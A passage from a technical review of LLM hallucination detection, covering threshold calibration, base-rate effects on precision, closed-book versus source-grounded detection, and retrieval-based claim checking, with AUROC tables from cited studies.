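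| Hallucinated answers | Errors flagged per 1,000 answers | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 27% | 216 | 146 | 60% |
| 78% | 624 | 44 | 93% |

The AUROC can be identical in all three rows, because it doesn't depend on how common the errors are. A company whose chatbot is usually right can therefore learn very little about its false alarms from a precision or F1 figure measured on a dataset where half the answers are wrong.

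A detector whose flags are right 17% of the time is useful if a person checks the flagged answers. The checker reads 230 answers instead of 1,000 and finds 40 of the 50 errors, and only 1.3% of the unflagged answers are wrong. If the system withholds flagged answers automatically, users lose 190 correct answers to avoid 40 wrong ones. To make half the flags right while still catching 80% of the errors, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4%.

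Catching 80% of errors with 20% false alarms is also rather optimistic. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector needs an AUROC of about 0.88 to do this. At an AUROC of 0.75, which is closer to what the training-free methods achieve, a detector with the same false-alarm rate would catch only about 55% of the errors.

### How many labelled answers a threshold needs

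The usual way to set a threshold is to label a sample of answers, called calibration data, and pick the value that gives the desired recall or false-alarm rate on that sample. A second labelled sample is then used to test the threshold, since results on the answers used to choose it will look too good.

The number of errors in the sample matters more than its total size. If 5% of answers are hallucinated, 500 labelled answers contain only about 25 errors. A threshold that catches 20 of them has a measured recall of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with that result, runs from 61% to 91%. Narrowing it to roughly 75% to 84% takes about 250 errors, or about 5,000 labelled answers. Labelling extra answers that look suspicious would take less work, but the sample could no longer be used to estimate how common errors are or how often an alarm would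 be false.

Published AUROCs have the same weakness when one class is small. The best single result in *HalluScan* is 0.915, for a method that measures agreement between samples, on Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to 50 TruthfulQA questions. The hallucination rate on this dataset is 93%, which leaves an average of only three or four right answers per model to compare with the wrong ones. Cherif says that this rate provides ample examples, but that is true only of wrong answers.

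Researchers often get a confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the test answers, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the AUROC for each. This can't make up for missing data. Cherif reports an interval of 0.883 to 0.976 for the agreement method on ARC-Challenge, but all five wrong answers behind it came from one model, SmolLM2, and resampling them gives little information about what other wrong answers would look like.

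### Moving a threshold

A threshold can fail on new questions even if the detector still ranks answers well. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, set thresholds for 19 methods on 500 calibration answers and tested them on 1,000 TriviaQA answers. They did this for every target recall from 0 to 1 and averaged the gap between target and result. A threshold that flagged everything, or nothing, would have an average gap of 0.5. These are the gaps for Llama-3-8B:

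| Method | Calibrated on TriviaQA | On Natural Questions | On GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| SAPLMA | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| INSIDE | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |

When the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset, most methods stayed within 0.05 of the target. Calibrating on one set of factual questions and testing on another usually made results moderately worse, and calibrating on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K made some thresholds almost useless. Semantic entropy was the least affected of the five methods. With GPT-4o-mini, calibrating on TriviaQA itself was often slightly worse than calibrating on Natural Questions, probably because the model gets few trivia questions wrong, which leaves few errors for setting a threshold.

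These gaps concern only recall, but the false-alarm rate can shift too. Bakman and colleagues found that typing errors and earlier chat turns did little harm to most methods, but an instruction to answer confidently weakened several of them. A new system prompt is therefore a reason to check the detector again.

Cherif's transfer test gives an extreme case. Thresholds chosen to maximise F1 on TruthfulQA or Natural Questions, where 93% and 74% of the answers were wrong, had an F1 of only 0.06 on ARC-Challenge, where 2.5% were wrong. Their F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on the first two datasets is no better than that of flagging every answer, which would score 0.96 on TruthfulQA and 0.85 on Natural Questions.

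Turning scores into probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the conversion is also fitted to particular data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states that its statistical guarantee no longer holds when the test data differ from the calibration data. One of its two methods adjusts token probabilities. When this method was applied to other mathematics problems, it gave worse confidence estimates than the unadjusted probabilities. Villani and colleagues claim that their entropy score needs no new threshold for a new model or task, but they built a separate reference function for each model and dataset pair.

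Changing the model is at least as risky as changing the subject. Models differ in wordiness and confidence, and their raw logits may also differ in level. A user who upgrades the model should label a new sample and set the threshold again.

### A checklist for published results

- Who wrote the answers: the tested model, another model or a person?
- What decided which answers were wrong, and did people check a sample of those labels? Were refusals counted as hallucinations?
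- How well does answer length do on the same labels?
- Did the researchers fix the direction of the score, the layer and any other settings before looking at the test answers?
- How many answers are in the smaller class, right or wrong, and how wide is the confidence interval?
- What share of the answers were hallucinated, and what would the false alarms look like at the share the reader expects?
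- Did the threshold come from separate data, and did anyone try it on another subject or model?

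## Whether closed-book errors are harder to detect

A source text should make hallucinations easier to catch for detectors that compare the answer with it. Scores of the model's own uncertainty, such as perplexity and semantic entropy, don't make that comparison, and they often do worse on datasets with passages than on closed-book trivia.

### The argument from available evidence

Suppose a hotel's web page gives the check-out time as 11 a.m., and a chatbot with that page in its prompt tells a guest noon. Anyone who reads the page can spot the mistake without knowing anything else about the hotel. A detector given the page might misread it, but it has all the information it needs to catch the error.

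When a chatbot answers from memory, the label for its answer depends on a fact that is not in the detector's input. The detector receives the question and the answer, and perhaps the model's probabilities and hidden states. These show at most what the model has learned, which may be wrong or out of date.

Let $y = 1$ if the answer is hallucinated. Write $a$ for the question and answer together, $h$ for whatever the detector can get from inside the model, and $c$ for a source text. The best possible closed-book score is the probability

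$$P(y = 1 \mid a, h)$$

and the best possible grounded score is $P(y = 1 \mid a, c)$. If the source settles every label, the grounded probability is always 0 or 1, and a perfect reader would have an AUROC of 1. The closed-book probability can be anywhere in between. Suppose a model learned one hotel's check-out time from a reliable site and another's from an outdated one. Its internal state could look the same for both answers, in which case no score computed from that state could separate the right answer from the wrong one.

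This argument is about the best possible detector, and real detectors may do far worse in both settings. The closed-book limit also applies only if the detector has no knowledge of its own, and a larger verifier model may have learned the check-out time. Even with a source, the correct label can be unclear, because people disagree about whether a passage supports a loosely worded sentence.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

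The most direct way to check an answer against a source text is to split the answer into claims, find the relevant passage for each, and test whether the passage entails the claim. For example, a chatbot for visitors that answers from a town's documents might say, "The Harbour Museum opened in 1974, three years after the town bought the building. It is closed on Mondays and has a café."

A language model first rewrites the answer as separate claims, replacing "it" with "the Harbour Museum" so that each claim makes sense alone. A search by keywords or embeddings then picks out passages for each claim. Finally, an entailment model estimates the probability that passage $d_j$ entails claim $c_i$. One simple way to combine the results is

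$$\text{support}_i = \max_j P(d_j \text{ entails } c_i), \qquad \text{hallucination score} = 1 - \min_i \text{support}_i$$

so that a claim needs one supporting passage, and the answer is only as good as its worst claim.

| Claim | What the documents contain | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1974 | "The museum opened its doors in 1974" | Supported |
| It opened three years after the town bought the building | The sentence above, and elsewhere "The town bought the customs house in 1971" | Neither passage supports it alone |
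| It is closed on Mondays | "Open Tuesday to Sunday, 10 to 5" | Supported if the model makes the inference |
| It has a café | Nothing | Unsupported |

The check correctly flags the café, which may exist but isn't in the documents. It will probably also flag the second claim, even though that claim is correct. To verify it, the system has to combine two passages, subtract one year from another and work out that the customs house is the museum's building. Giving the entailment model both passages at once would help, but the system first has to pick the right pair, and 20 passages make 190 pairs.

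Splitting can also change the meaning. "Admission is free for residents" might become "Admission is free", which the documents contradict. The maximum in the formula causes a different problem when documents conflict. If last year's leaflet mentions a café and this year's says it has closed, the old leaflet is enough for the claim that there is a café to pass.

Small error rates per claim add up over a long answer. If the check wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, an answer with 20 supported claims has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Trained classifiers such as LettuceDetect skip the splitting step by processing the source and the answer together, but they still have to make the same inferences.

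### Why models state guesses as facts

Closed-book errors would be much easier to detect if models always answered "I don't know" when they lacked the information. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing both make this less likely.

The argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to produce text like its training data, and relates generation to the simpler task of classifying statements as true or false. A model that generated only true statements could also classify them, because one could check how probable it makes a given statement. If the training data give no basis for telling certain true statements from false ones, a model that generates such statements will sometimes generate false ones. Unlike spelling, a minor official's birthday follows no pattern that a model can learn, and any of 365 dates makes an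 equally fluent sentence. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which proposes a questionnaire for rating how reliable a model seems to its users, summarises the result as a lower bound on the rate of confident falsehoods.

Later training could in principle teach a model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring of benchmarks discourages this. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right expects 0.2 points from guessing and 0 from declining, so it should always guess. If the test instead deducted $c$ points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability $p$ of being right would pay only when

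$$p - c(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. If it loses three points, the threshold is 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards to change their scoring, and they expect new hallucination tests to help less.

Human feedback can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that a reward model trained on their ratings learns this preference. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, raters also prefer answers that agree with them, which may encourage a model to go along with a false assumption in a question.

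These incentives explain confident wording, but a confidently worded answer can still have a low probability. A model with no information about someone's birthday may write "She was born on 14 June" without a hedge, even though its probability is spread over dozens of dates. Its token entropy is then high, its sampled answers differ, and an uncertainty score can detect the error. *The System Hallucination Scale* also cites evidence that larger models' confidence is reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

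Closed-book errors are difficult to detect when the model gives them a high probability, and these include self-consistent errors. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Confidence*, call this "outside-boundary confidence". They measure how stable an answer is over several randomised passes through the model and combine this with an ordinary uncertainty score. The combination beat uncertainty scores alone on three question-answering benchmarks. An error that is the same in every pass would presumably still be hard to detect.

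### Results across datasets

In the HaloScope experiments, whether closed-book errors appear harder to detect depends on which datasets are compared. With LLaMA-2-7b-chat, HaloScope, which learns from the hidden states of unlabelled answers, had an AUROC of 0.940 on TyDi QA, where the model gets a passage, and 0.774 on closed-book TriviaQA. But on CoQA, which also provides passages, its AUROC was 0.764, slightly lower than on TriviaQA.

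Lexical similarity fell from 0.760 on TriviaQA to 0.444 on TyDi QA, which is worse than guessing. Du and colleagues also asked the model to evaluate its own answers. This method scored 0.557 on TriviaQA, 0.460 on CoQA and 0.554 on TyDi QA, so it did no better on the datasets with passages. TruthfulQA belongs with TriviaQA in this comparison, although the paper labels it "open-book".

The OpenHalDet comparison by Li and colleagues is more useful here because it covers more datasets and runs the same detectors on all of them. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SAPLMA and PRISM are probes trained on truth labels.

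| Detector | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | SQuAD v2 | CoQA | HotpotQA | RAGTruth | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Source text in the prompt* | *No* | *No* | *Yes* | *Yes* | *Yes* | *Yes* | *Yes* |
| Perplexity | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
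| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| PRISM | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Every detector in the table does better on TriviaQA than on any dataset with a source text. For all four models in the main test, the averages for text-only, token-probability and internal-state methods are higher on TriviaQA than on any of the seven datasets that supply a passage or document. The same was true in a smaller test with Llama-3.3-70B, except that internal-state methods did better on HaluEval's questions than on TriviaQA.

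Closed-book errors aren't generally easy to detect, though. TruthfulQA is also closed-book, and perplexity does worse on it than on any dataset in the table that has sources. Its questions invite popular misconceptions, to which a model may assign fairly high probability. Perplexity's scores on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA differ by 0.29, which is more than the difference between TriviaQA and any dataset with sources. The kind of question matters a great deal, and comparing different datasets can't separate its effect from that of a source text.

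The lower figures also need some caution, because Li and colleagues chose each score's direction from its test results, so no AUROC can fall below 0.5, and because the TruthfulQA and XSum tests with the smaller Llama model had only 154 and 200 answers. This could make weak detectors look slightly better than they are, but it can't explain results around 0.9 on TriviaQA.

None of the 16 detectors checks claims against the source as a separate step. The sampling methods compare answers with each other, and the probes use the passage only as part of the model's prompt. These results therefore provide little evidence about claim-by-claim checking, where the argument from available evidence applies most directly.

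Having a source text hasn't guaranteed good detection on RAGTruth either. Most of the methods that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested on it scored close to chance, perhaps because other models generated the answers. *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting answers that conflict with supplied context, reports no uncertainty scores on RAGTruth because a substitute model's uncertainty is a poor match for that of the model that generated the answer. But the toolkit's tests on SQuAD 2.0 used Qwen3-4B's own answers, and the three best uncertainty scores still reached only 0.588 to 0.674.

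### The same questions with and without passages

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, come closer to a fair comparison. They gave Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B 500 questions from SQuAD v2, with and without the passages, and ran the same detectors in both conditions. Their own method samples answers to several paraphrases of a question and groups them by a combination of exact matching, embedding similarity and entailment. They also tested this grouping separately with ordinary semantic entropy.

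| Score | Llama, with passage | Llama, without | Qwen, with passage | Qwen, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.614 | 0.766 | 0.533 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy, combined grouping | 0.730 | 0.800 | 0.706 | 0.701 |
| P(True) | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.650 | 0.719 |
| Token log-likelihood | 0.602 | 0.654 | 0.593 | 0.558 |
| Embedding-based score | 0.755 | 0.728 | 0.702 | 0.634 |

Semantic entropy did much better without the passages, with an AUROC about 0.15 higher for Llama and 0.14 higher for Qwen. P(True) also improved. The embedding-based score got worse, but by amounts that could be due to chance. Token entropy had AUROCs between 0.24 and 0.30 in all four conditions, which suggests its sign was backwards. With the sign reversed, it would score 0.74 and 0.77 for Llama and 0.71 and 0.70 for Qwen, so the passages made almost no difference to it.

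Tong and colleagues attribute the low AUROCs with passages to the rarity of hallucinations, which can be roughly estimated from the published F1 scores. Flagging every answer gives an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of wrong answers, so a detector's best F1 should be at least that high. The published scores imply that roughly 79% of Llama's answers and 72% of Qwen's were wrong without the passages. With the passages, at most 16% of Llama's answers (about 80) and 7.5% of Qwen's (about 37) were wrong.

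Rare errors make an AUROC less certain but don't lower it on average, so they don't explain the fall. Part of the fall seems to come from how semantic entropy groups answers. A model given a passage may copy "Paris" in one sample and "the city of Paris in northern France" in the next. Strict two-way entailment puts these in different groups, so a correct answer looks uncertain. With the combined grouping, the difference between the two conditions shrinks to 0.07 for Llama and disappears for Qwen.

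Labelling mistakes could account for more of the difference. Suppose the labelling method wrongly rejects 5% of right answers. If 900 of 1,000 answers written with passages were right, it would label 45 of them as hallucinations, alongside the 100 real ones. Nearly a third of the answers labelled as hallucinations would then be correct. If only 200 of 1,000 answers were right without passages, it would label 10 of them as hallucinations, alongside 800 real ones, so only about 1% of the answers with that label would be correct. If the mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to score about 0.71 with passages and 0.80 without. Labelling mistakes may also lower the scores on other datasets where a passage makes most answers right.

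The errors may also differ with and without a passage. A passage lets the model answer most questions it would otherwise have guessed at, and guesses are the errors that sampling detects best. The remaining errors are cases where the model misread the text, and it may misread it the same way in every sample.

SQuAD also complicates the closed-book condition because people wrote its questions while looking at a passage, and some are hard to interpret without it. A question about "the treaty" could refer to any treaty, so the model's answers will vary for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of history. This would raise semantic entropy on questions the model gets wrong and make the score look better at detecting errors without passages.

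Minut and colleagues also compared detection with and without passages in their spilled-energy experiments. With Llama-3-Instruct on the same HotpotQA questions, adding the passages raised spilled energy's detection score from 0.86 to 0.93 but lowered that of a probe trained on labels from 0.83 to 0.76.

### When the passage doesn't contain the answer

A token's probability depends on everything in the prompt, so perplexity can respond to a source text without a separate check. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) studied when this works, using HotpotQA and SQuAD with four models of roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters.

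They first had each model answer from retrieved passages and then make a small unsupported change to a short answer, such as changing a name or date. They kept the changes that a judge model labelled unsupported, and matched supported and unsupported answers by length. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 in all eight pairings of model and dataset, while length had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53.

They also ran three detectors that compare the answer with the source: BERTScore, an entailment model, and LettuceDetect. The best of the three scored 0.68 to 0.84, and perplexity scored higher in every pairing. So a detector that compares an answer with the source doesn't necessarily outperform an uncertainty score.

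These errors were planted, though, and the model had the right date in its prompt, so a different date was improbable. Perplexity was much weaker on 875 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth's question-answering part, where its AUROC averaged 0.584 over the four models. Mean token probability averaged 0.632, and combining several probability scores with the embedding distance between the answer and the source raised the average only to 0.643.

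Ansari and Agrahari then limited retrieval to the top-ranked passage, let the models answer normally, and had a judge model label the answers. In two of the eight pairings, perplexity's AUROC was well below chance, meaning that unsupported answers were usually more probable than supported ones. The table gives the number of unsupported answers out of 100, followed by perplexity's AUROC.

| Passages retrieved | Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD |
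|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71, 0.285 | 93, 0.200 |
| 2 | 30, 0.754 | 43, 0.757 |
| 3 | 32, 0.790 | 43, 0.759 |
| 4 | 26, 0.825 | 48, 0.827 |

Ansari and Agrahari found two recurring causes when they looked at the answers. Some answers declined to answer the question but repeated names from it that weren't in the passage. Others supplied missing information from memory. If the passage lacks a birth year that the model learned well, the model can supply the year with high probability, and the judge will label it unsupported.

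An answer that the passage doesn't support may still be true, so part of the reversal may come from how a hallucination is defined. Low perplexity might be a sign both that an answer is true and that the passage doesn't support it. Ansari and Agrahari didn't report how many of the unsupported answers were true, which would have helped to separate truth from support.

The size of the reversal is uncertain because only seven of Qwen's answers with one passage were supported, and the 95% interval for its AUROC runs from 0.07 to 0.40. Ansari and Agrahari chose these two pairings because they reversed, and ran the tests with more passages as a separate experiment. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, perplexity scored only 0.62 to 0.66 with two to four passages, so extra passages don't always make it a good detector.

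### Two claims and a test

A good argument and some evidence support the claim that a detector works better when it can compare the answer with a source text. On HaluEval, facts retrieved from Wikipedia made ChatGPT much better at recognising false answers to questions, though hardly any better with dialogue. In the Mu-SHROOM competition, systems that used retrieved text usually beat those that didn't.

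The claim that uncertainty scores also work better with a source text has much weaker support. These scores depend on whether the model is uncertain when it is wrong, and a source text can change both its uncertainty and its errors. The text may remove the easy errors, or it may omit information that the model then supplies from memory with high confidence. This also applies to Semantic Energy and other scores based on raw logits, because they measure the model's state and don't compare the answer with the text.

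Comparing closed-book and grounded results directly mixes up two changes. The model writes different answers when it has a passage, and the detector has different information. To separate the effects, a researcher could cross them:

| | Detector without the passage | Detector with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers without the passage | Ordinary closed-book detection | Evidence added after the answer |
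| Model answers with the passage | Source withheld from the detector | Ordinary grounded detection |

Cells in the same row share the same answers and labels, so any difference between them is due to the detector's access to the passage. Moving down a column changes the answers but not the detector's access. Tong and colleagues compared the top-left cell with the bottom-right one, so both the answers and the access changed. HaluEval's retrieval test is closer to a comparison within the top row, but it used false answers that ChatGPT was instructed to write.

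For perplexity, the researcher would fill the off-diagonal cells by running a finished answer through the model again, with the passage added to or removed from the prompt. Sampling scores need more care, because new samples drawn with a passage may answer the question differently from the original. Comparing the original answer with those samples would test whether answers given with and without the passage agree, which semantic entropy alone does not measure.

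The questions would have to make sense without their passages, and every cell would need the same definition of a wrong answer. For the main comparison, it is better to define a wrong answer as a false one, because that definition applies in all four cells. The researcher could separately label whether the passage supports each answer, to find answers that are true but missing from the passage. People should check a sample of the labels in each row, since the same rate of labelling mistakes distorts the results more when few answers are wrong. The test would also need enough questions to produce a few hundred wrong answers even when the model has the passage, which means several thousand questions at the error rates in the SQuAD test.

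### Adding evidence by retrieval

After the model gives a closed-book answer, the system can search for documents and run the claim-by-claim check against them. For "She was born in Leeds in 1950", it would find a biography of the person and check both the place and the year. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) treats this as a separate family of detectors, which compare a model's output with databases, encyclopedias and other trusted sources.

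Checking a claim against retrieved text tests whether the text supports the claim. This shows whether the claim is true only if the source is right and the search finds the relevant part. The check can accept a false claim because an unreliable website repeats it, or reject a true claim that is too obscure for the search to find.

The second problem can produce many false alarms, and it probably caused some of the mistaken flags when Obeso and colleagues had Claude label entities. Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are false and the system flags all 10. If the search finds support for only 70% of the true claims, the system also flags 27 true claims, so only 10 of its 37 flags are correct.

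Retrieval can also take place before the model answers, which may prevent some errors because the model can use the documents. But the results with a single passage show what can go wrong if the search misses the decisive fact, and adding more passages can add irrelevant ones that mislead the model.

Running time depends mostly on how much text the system generates and how many searches it makes. An answer with 30 claims and five passages per claim needs 30 searches, 150 entailment tests and at least one call to a language model to split the answer into claims. Li and colleagues' timings for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct suggest that the entailment tests take relatively little of that time. On one graphics processor, SelfCheckGPT's entailment version took 441 seconds for 100 answers, almost all of it spent generating five extra samples for each answer. Scoring took about 0.05 seconds per answer.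 Computing perplexity took 4.5 seconds for all 100 answers.

If the system already has the source, a grounded check can be faster than sampling. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer added one reply of 68 tokens on average and took 174 seconds per 100 answers. A call to split an answer into claims might take about as long for short answers. Li and colleagues didn't time any searches, which add waiting time and often a fee. A web search may also send a user's private information to another company.

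Retrieving less is one way to save money. The *Large Language Models Hallucination* survey describes a method that updates a statistical estimate after each retrieval and uses it to determine whether to continue. A simpler system might search only when perplexity or semantic entropy is high, but that would leave self-consistent errors unchecked, and outside evidence is most useful for those errors. Also checking a random sample of the confident answers would at least show how many errors the system misses.
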